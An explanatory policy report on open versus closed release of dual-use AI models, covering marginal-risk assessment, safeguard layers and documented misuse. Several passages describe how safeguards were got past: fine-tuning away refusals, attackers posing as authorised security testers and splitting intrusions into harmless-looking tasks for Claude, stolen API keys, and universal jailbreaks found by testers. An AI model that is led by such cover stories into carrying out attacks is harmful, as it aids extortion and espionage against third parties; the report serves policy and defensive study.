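# Open and closed release of dual-use AI, and who controls misuse

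## What do open and closed release mean?

After training an AI model, a developer can keep it in-house, offer it through a website, or publish the file that makes it work so that anyone can download a copy. Researchers, companies and governments have argued over this choice since 2019, mostly because some models have dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that serve harmful purposes as readily as legitimate ones. Misuse means using an AI system to harm others, deliberately or recklessly, whether the user is an outsider, the developer or a government.

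Finding flaws in software is the clearest current example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being unusually secure. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, who patched it. The discovery would have been just as useful to someone who wanted to knock out firewalls. That person would have searched in much the same way, and would have differed only in what they did with the flaw after finding it.

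AI is also dual use because people can alter a model designed purely for good purposes to serve bad ones, as Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access*. So a developer has to consider both how people will use a model and how they might alter it.

### Weights, safeguards and ways round them

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. The weights stay on machines the developer owns or rents, and users send requests and receive answers. Ordinary users do this through a web page, and programmers through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests.

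Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. They add others around the model: filters that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, limits on how much one person can ask, and bans for people who break the rules.

Two common ways to get round a model's safeguards are jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and people can try it on any model they can talk to. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training. People mostly use it for innocent ends, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of a trade, but it can also remove a model's refusals. It requires either the weights or a hosted service that offers fine-tuning to its customers. A person who runs a private copy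 can simply leave off the outside filters.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot publish just enough of a model for the good uses, because no amount of know-how is enough for the beneficial uses but too little for the harmful ones. For example, the makers of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This made the model useless to people without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full. Shevlane's alternative starts from the fact that weights are both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the weights, and can then allow some uses and block others.

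### The range of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged release options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release, which means giving access to a few parties first and to more later, fits awkwardly in that list because it is a schedule for moving through the levels and not really a level itself. Vetting users is a separate choice, which a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads.

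The following account of what a developer keeps and gives up at each step draws on Solaiman and on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024).

| Step | Who can see use? | Who can refuse a use? | Who can change the safeguards? | Who can withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
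| Vetted partners, on a hosted service | The developer | The developer, who also picks the partners | The developer | The developer, partner by partner |
| Public hosted service | The developer, through accounts and logs | The developer, through filters, limits and bans | The developer; customers in part, if the service sells fine-tuning | The developer |
| Downloadable weights | Nobody by default; a hosting company may see some use | Nobody, for private copies; licences are hard to enforce | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Nobody; the developer can only stop offering new downloads |
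| Full open source (weights, code and training data) | As for downloadable weights | As for downloadable weights | Anyone, who can also retrain the model from scratch given the resources | Nobody |

Control shifts when people can download the model. Until then, the developer holds nearly every power in the table. Afterwards, nobody can withdraw the model, and anyone with the means can change it. In practice, the shift is less clear-cut, for a few reasons.

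A developer can try to restrict downloads to approved people. Solaiman considers this a real but unreliable barrier, because researchers share files with each other and the developer can't see them do it. Many people who use an open-weight model never download it, but rent it from a hosting company instead. The company knows what it is running, and Kapoor and colleagues note that developers could work with such companies on monitoring.

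Hardware costs also limit who can run a model that anyone may download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised processors, which together cost about $200,000, not including servers. Small models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, could already run on a personal computer. People with a modest budget can get around much of this barrier by renting machines.

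In software, "open source" means that people can read, change and share the code. Most so-called open-source AI models, however, are open-weight models, whose developers may keep the training data secret and forbid some uses in the licence. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operational records and controls, applications, and human labour. Each component can be open to a different degree, and they argue that lawmakers who think only in terms of open and closed will write bad law.

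Finer distinctions than open and closed are surely needed for questions of competition or scientific research. A scientist who wants to know where a model's biases come from, for example, needs the training data, not just the weights. The simple division loses much less when the question is misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to run the model, alter it and pass it on. Kapoor and colleagues keep the two-way split for roughly this reason, though they admit it is reductive. The finer vocabulary has also not produced agreement on what to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

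### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues name five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones.

1. Access is broader. Even where a developer limits who may have the weights, the limits are hard to enforce, so the weights may in effect be public.
2. Users can customise the model far more. They can fine-tune it, compress it or cut parts out of it, and they can train away its refusals. Closed developers who sell fine-tuning face a version of the same problem, but they decide which methods to allow.
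3. Users can run the model locally, on their own machines, so they need not send their data to the developer.
4. The developer cannot recall it. Taking down the official download page does nothing about existing copies, which people can go on sharing directly with one another.
5. Monitoring is weak. By default the developer does not see what anyone asks the model to do.

Critics and defenders of open release often point to the same properties on this list. Running a model locally lets a hospital keep patient records in the building, but it also lets a fraudster avoid monitoring. A researcher who studies human behavior, including toxic speech, may need a model without its filters, and so might a harasser. Once the weights are public, no developer can limit local use to hospitals.

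The fourth deserves extra weight because a developer can release a closed model later but cannot take back an open release. This is a good argument for waiting when the risks are unclear, though it weakens if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. The list alone does not establish that open release does much harm, because some of the control the developer gives up may have been preventing very little.

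### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

The modern argument began on 14 February 2019, when the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but published only a small version of it. At the time, AI researchers usually shared their models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the feared uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the full model, but hoped that delaying its release would give the field time to discuss what to do.

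*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, reported that academics had reacted mostly negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected a bid for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that the intent deserved applause but that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted". His institute nevertheless adopted a staged release for Grover, a similar model.

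OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. The first had 124 million parameters, or weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Selected partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report on the episode, the release was staged to leave time between versions for weighing risks and benefits. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

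The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, a small difference that OpenAI took as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In the November announcement, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

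That was not very reassuring. By November the smaller versions were on an unknown number of private computers, and OpenAI itself acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. By contrast, OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and offered access through an API from June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things other than the disinformation campaigns OpenAI had prepared for, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

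So the closed model had hundreds of known misusers and the downloadable one had none. GPT-3 was more capable, which gave people more reason to misuse it, and OpenAI could see what its customers were doing. The difference therefore doesn't show that hosting attracts misuse. Any comparison of open and closed models by counting incidents has the same problem, because the amount of misuse detected depends on how closely someone can monitor use.

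Shevlane also used GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, which lets people use a model under controls without possessing it. Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Laboratories that make DNA to order already work in a similar way, screening each order for dangerous sequences. GPT-2's release was not structured access, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped users from modifying them.

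Solaiman's survey of models released from 2018 to 2022 found that large companies moved towards more closed releases after GPT-2, while the most open models tended to come from smaller groups founded on a commitment to openness. Leaks made two later models more open than their developers intended at the time. In August 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service. It planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Users easily got round the filter against sexual images, and pornography made with offshoots of the model soon spread online, including pictures resembling real people who had not consented. In March 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. Those weights also leaked quickly, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard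 Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain about the release strategy.

Companies have since changed their positions on open release more than once. Meta championed open models, but in July 2025, as Nobel and colleagues recount, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. A week later OpenAI, by then a leading seller of closed models, published an open-weight model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in January that the company might have been "on the wrong side of history". Safety alone seems unlikely to explain these reversals.

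Mythos Preview revived the idea of giving a few parties access first. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026 and gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. In October, Anthropic expanded its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users abilities that the public does not get, into three tiers that security professionals can apply to join. Unlike OpenAI with the early versions of GPT-2, Anthropic kept the weights and can cut off a user's access.

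### The two questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement since 2019 comes down to two questions, one of which is how much misuse occurs under each kind of release. A useful answer has to address marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause without it. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 reports illustrate that a raw count of misuse establishes little.

The other is who decides what counts as misuse. Under closed release the developer does, and its judgments can be debatable. Stable Diffusion's filter mainly blocked sexual images and let through violence and gore, which reflects a moral position not everyone shares. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 banned spam, left uses such as social media posts to case-by-case review, and discouraged outside programmers from building open-ended chatbots. In late 2022 OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had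 good reasons for the change, but the customers it had discouraged from building one had no say in it.

Kapoor and colleagues see a benefit in open weights because they let other people set different limits. Shevlane replies that publishing weights lets each user do as they like but gives them no say over what other users do. Better data on misuse would not resolve this disagreement, because someone could accept that keeping Mythos Preview closed prevents many attacks and still object to Anthropic choosing who can use it.

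## How is the risk added by a release measured?

Marginal risk is much easier to define than to measure. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system and how.

### Six steps, applied to phishing

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its victim, such as an email that mentions a colleague by name. Kapoor and colleagues used their steps to assess a 2023 paper by Hazell on spear phishing with language models. Hazell covered some steps well and missed others, so the paper helps show what each step involves.

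1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and the resources they have. Hazell did this clearly: the attackers are people with little skill, who plan the scam themselves and leave the writing to a model. An intelligence service would work differently and needs its own analysis.
2. Describe the existing risk. How much spear phishing goes on without open-weight models, and how much damage does it do? Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no estimate of the total. Without one, it is hard to say whether a 10% increase would matter.
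3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter suspicious messages, whoever or whatever wrote them. Hazell mentioned some defences but hardly examined how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. This would be evidence that emails written with an open-weight model get past the filters more often, say, or fool more people than the emails scammers could already send. Hazell had none on getting past the filters.
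5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Email providers can improve their filters, perhaps with AI. Hazell discussed defences of this kind, but not whether anyone needs them on top of the existing ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. If scammers could already write emails cheaply, for instance, making the writing cheaper still will change little. Hazell did not spell out assumptions like this one.

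The fourth step requires a baseline to compare the release with. It could be today's world, or one in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API version is safe, because people can jailbreak closed models too.

### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies in this way, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They found no real evidence of marginal risk in four of the seven. A paper on disinformation, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts that moderators keep deleting, which is probably the larger expense. A paper on cyberattacks didn't compare open-weight models with what attackers could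 find online or get from a jailbroken closed model.

They also assessed two threats themselves, judging the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent and low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, and a closed model could also do it. When shown a piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, both ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 spotted the problem.

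That second judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In early 2024, the evidence concerned models that could explain a flaw in a few lines of code that somebody had pasted in. Two years later, Mythos Preview found the old flaw in OpenBSD. The judgment may well have been right at the time, but it is of little use in assessing the release of a model with Mythos Preview's abilities. Its assumptions were listed, so a reader can see which ones to check again.

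Another difficulty is the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But it is easy to conclude that there is no marginal risk because nobody has shown one, and that mistake could do serious harm because released weights cannot be recalled. They also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

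### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how the baseline changes the answer. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and 100 attackers would use it over the coming year if they could. If the developer keeps the model closed, its safeguards will stop 80 of them. Another company will publish an equally capable open-weight model in five months, whatever the first developer does. How much risk does the first developer add by publishing its weights today?

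Let an attacker-year be one attacker having the capability for one year. If the developer publishes today, the total for the year is 100 attacker-years. If it doesn't, only 20 attackers have the capability for the first five months, which makes 20 × 5/12, or about 8 attacker-years. All 100 have it for the other seven months, which makes about 58. The total is then about 67, so publishing today adds 33. There is a shorter way to the same answer:

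attackers the safeguards would stop × capability lag in years = 80 × 5/12 ≈ 33

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In this example, open release adds less than 80, which is the figure if the other company is ignored, but more than zero, because it makes the capability available sooner even if it is coming out anyway. The amount added falls toward zero as the lag shrinks, and is only about 7 with a lag of one month.

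| Invented example: attacker-years added by open release | 12-month lag | 5-month lag | 1-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 80 of 100 attackers | 80 | 33 | 7 |
| Safeguards stop 40 of 100 attackers | 40 | 17 | 3 |

Halving the lag reduces the added risk exactly as much as halving the number of attackers the safeguards stop, so an argument about open release is incomplete if it mentions only one of the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of open ones.

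The example treats every month alike, though the early months may be the worst, before defenders have fixed the flaws that the model can find. It assumes the second company's date is fixed, but an open release might prompt that company to hurry or give it something to build on. It also counts attackers rather than damage, and it omits the benefit to defenders who would use the open weights to protect themselves.

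Realistic inputs are also hard to find. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed attempt to estimate them. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and, for each, estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, first without AI and then with it. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. But when nine security experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The 100 in the example above is a quantity of this kind. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their baseline is also a world without AI, so the results do not distinguish the risk added by open release from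 that added by closed release.

### What the US government decided to watch

In 2024 the US government also lacked measurements of this risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, had to report to the president on models with widely available weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), NTIA considered restricting such weights, monitoring them, or accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time". According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

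NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. The government would support research into the safety of powerful models and their uses, maintain indicators for each type of risk, develop thresholds for those indicators, and track how far open models lag behind leading closed ones. NTIA would accept later restrictions on model weights if the evidence warranted them.

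This was a reasonable response to thin evidence, though it put off the hardest part, setting the thresholds. The lag is also a hard indicator to interpret, because when it shrinks, each open release adds less to what closed models already offer, but dangerous abilities reach everyone sooner.

### The moving baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that companies can each justify a release by expecting the others to release too. If both companies in the invented example finish their models on the same day and each expects the other to publish, each calculates that the lag is zero and that its own release adds no risk, so both publish. If both had held back, their safeguards would have stopped 80 attackers. Their arithmetic is correct, but each company takes the other's decision as given. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from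 competitors as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The same thing can happen over time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the number of successful attacks by less than 10% over the previous release. If ten releases in a row each raise it by 8%, every one passes, but the number of attacks more than doubles. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

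Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account. OpenAI's framework let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. Under Meta's framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if some catastrophe could not happen without that particular model, so the second of two equally dangerous models would probably never reach it.

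Williams and colleagues remark that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it reduce safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also doubt that AI companies know enough to compare their own risks with a competitor's. Developers struggle to measure what their own models can do, and they often keep their safeguards secret from one another. A company that underrates a rival's safeguards might weaken its own for no reason, and others might then follow.

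Still, the moving baseline does show a single developer how much risk its own release would add. If thousands of people already have an equally capable model on their computers, withholding another one protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed standards could hold back the developers who follow them while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

One reply to the objection is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the invented series would show an increase of 116% rather than 8%. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they at least state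 which.

Another reply is to set an absolute threshold, a level of total expected harm above which nobody should release a model, whatever others have done. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* favors measuring the increase in risk for most existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, but in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Thresholds for total harm are difficult to use, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability.

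*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine the two approaches. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They would set the scrutiny of an open release by how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simpler check. These tiers also shift as closed models improve, so a model well below the best of 2026 may be far more capable than anything from 2023. The framework therefore depends heavily on a further step, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

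The dispute looks less deep when we consider who is deciding. A developer acting alone cannot undo its rivals' releases, so it makes sense for it to measure the risk its own release would add. A government, or a group of developers able to make a binding agreement, can influence all the releases at once, so the relevant measure for them is the total risk, even if each release adds only a little.

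### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reasoned that testing the model as released would reveal little, because a determined attacker would fine-tune it first. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

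The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

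The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. A model with "High" capability would, for example, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of four in-house biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

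The training made little difference to hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them, and OpenAI released it.

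This work went far beyond what most developers of open-weight models had done. The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models for harm, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But the study measured only part of what the six steps call for. Wallace and colleagues admit that they treated test scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk. They did not estimate how many attackers there are or how well existing defences would hold.

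The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Two other Chinese companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI cited these as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The case for release grew stronger within weeks, although gpt-oss had not become any safer. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach high-risk levels even if no single release increased the risk by much.

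Outsiders had a limited role. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted eight by METR's count and nine by OpenAI's. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI would not publish the scores at which it would have rated the model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology, but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to a High rating.

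Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured its model against "a moving target" without external oversight. This criticism is a little harsh, given the work of METR and SecureBio, though neither could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

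## How far do closed models prevent misuse?

In the invented example of two companies, the closed developer's safeguards stopped 80 of 100 attackers, but nobody knows the real proportion. The best evidence comes from developers' accounts of the misuse they caught and from outside testers who measure how long the safeguards take to defeat. This evidence suggests that closed models prevent misuse by careless users fairly well, but much less well by patient ones, who sometimes get weeks of help before the developer stops them.

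### Six layers of safeguards

Developers of closed models usually combine several safeguards, hoping that whatever gets past one will meet another.

Trained refusals work best on requests whose wording makes the harm plain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used anonymous sources instead. But a model's only evidence is the conversation itself. A Chinese app studio had Claude play thousands of invented people on dating apps, under instructions that read like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was not visible in any single chat.

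Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers for forbidden material, and they can block an exchange that the main model would have allowed. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Two other scientists used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, and the classifier let most of that work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and research on venoms and toxins can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. A stricter classifier would also block more legitimate scientists.

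Monitoring across sessions can reveal a pattern that no single request contains. One customer used Claude to obtain European goods for Russian government and defence buyers despite trade controls. Each step was mundane, such as asking for a price or looking up a supplier. But monitoring depends on records, and some business customers use services that keep none of their content, as the platform behind the chikungunya application did. Monitoring also tends to catch misuse late, because a pattern takes time to appear.

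Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs that, for example, someone is reselling access or using Claude from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks do little against a person using somebody else's account. Programs usually connect to an API with a key, which works like a password, and customers often expose their keys online by accident. In spring 2026 a French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the attacks in with the owners' normal traffic. Checking a reseller's identity also doesn't identify the people who buy access from them, and one account turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

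A ban cuts off an account immediately, but its user can open another. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the platform's operator returned within days.

A developer can withdraw a model without having to tell good users from bad, but the good users lose it too. Withdrawal also achieves little if a similar model is still available. For example, a researcher working on bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, apparently for ordinary reasons, and then continued with Claude Haiku 4.5.

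How well the layers work together depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose that refusals, filters and monitoring each miss one attempt in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same cover story fools every layer, the figure stays close to one in ten. Attackers look for such a cover story. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several at once.

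### Two attacks in 2025

Two cases that Anthropic published in 2025 show the layers failing. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), a criminal used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands by itself, in an extortion scheme that may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month. They included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned for ways in, collected passwords and helped decide which data to steal. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

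The criminal had given Claude Code standing instructions, which included the claim that the work was authorised security testing. Real security testers do much the same things, so the claim was hard to dismiss from the conversation alone. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the criminal had taken the data and delivered ransom notes. Anthropic began developing a filter specifically for this kind of activity only after the bans.

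The second case involved a more professional attacker, a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group's espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates from the volume and speed of Claude's activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving permission.

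Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information presented as secret, so the spies had to check them.

The spies got past Claude's trained refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and using software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. By then the group had stolen data, and there was evidence that it had handed its access to other teams. The bans could not remove the spies from networks they had already entered.

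Closed release probably shortened these attacks but did not prevent them. Neither case shows how much harm the attackers would have done without Claude. The spies relied mainly on hacking tools that anyone can download, and they might have managed with another model. But if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI developer could have noticed the campaign or warned the victims.

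### Anthropic's cases from 2026

The September 2026 report covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A hacker working alone with stolen keys targeted 42 organisations and people connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took a victim's key and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

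Anthropic did better against propaganda. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic cut off the agency's access before the sites found a real audience. Propagandists need time to build a following, which gives monitoring time to work, whereas one of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

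Apart from one attempt at copying a model, none of these cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic points out that these models have much stronger safeguards against hacking, which is probably part of the explanation. Staff at Z.ai (known as Zhipu in China) tried to draw on Fable's hacking skills and gave up. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. But Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected users, which would have limited the number of cases anyway, and it can report only the misuse it detects.

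Zhipu's switch also points to a limit on what any one developer can do. The filters confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. The chikungunya platform sent its refused requests to a competitor's model. A safeguard therefore reduces harm only by the difference between the model it protects and the next best one the attacker can get. The gain is real if the alternative is much weaker, but small if a rival offers an equally good model with looser rules.

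### How long it takes to break the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has experts attack the safeguards of leading models to measure how hard an attacker has to try, which misuse reports cannot show. The experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests.

Safeguards against biological misuse took much longer to break on the later of two leading systems released six months apart, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later system required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Even so, the institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models gave forbidden answers almost as accurately as similar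 models with no safeguards.

Biology is among the best-defended subjects, so the comparison makes the industry's defences look stronger than they generally are. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's attack team, gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that a model's capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The biggest factor was how much work the developer had put into its defences.

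By 2026, safeguards against hacking also took hours to break. The Decoder reported that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security site Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A government order followed a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5.

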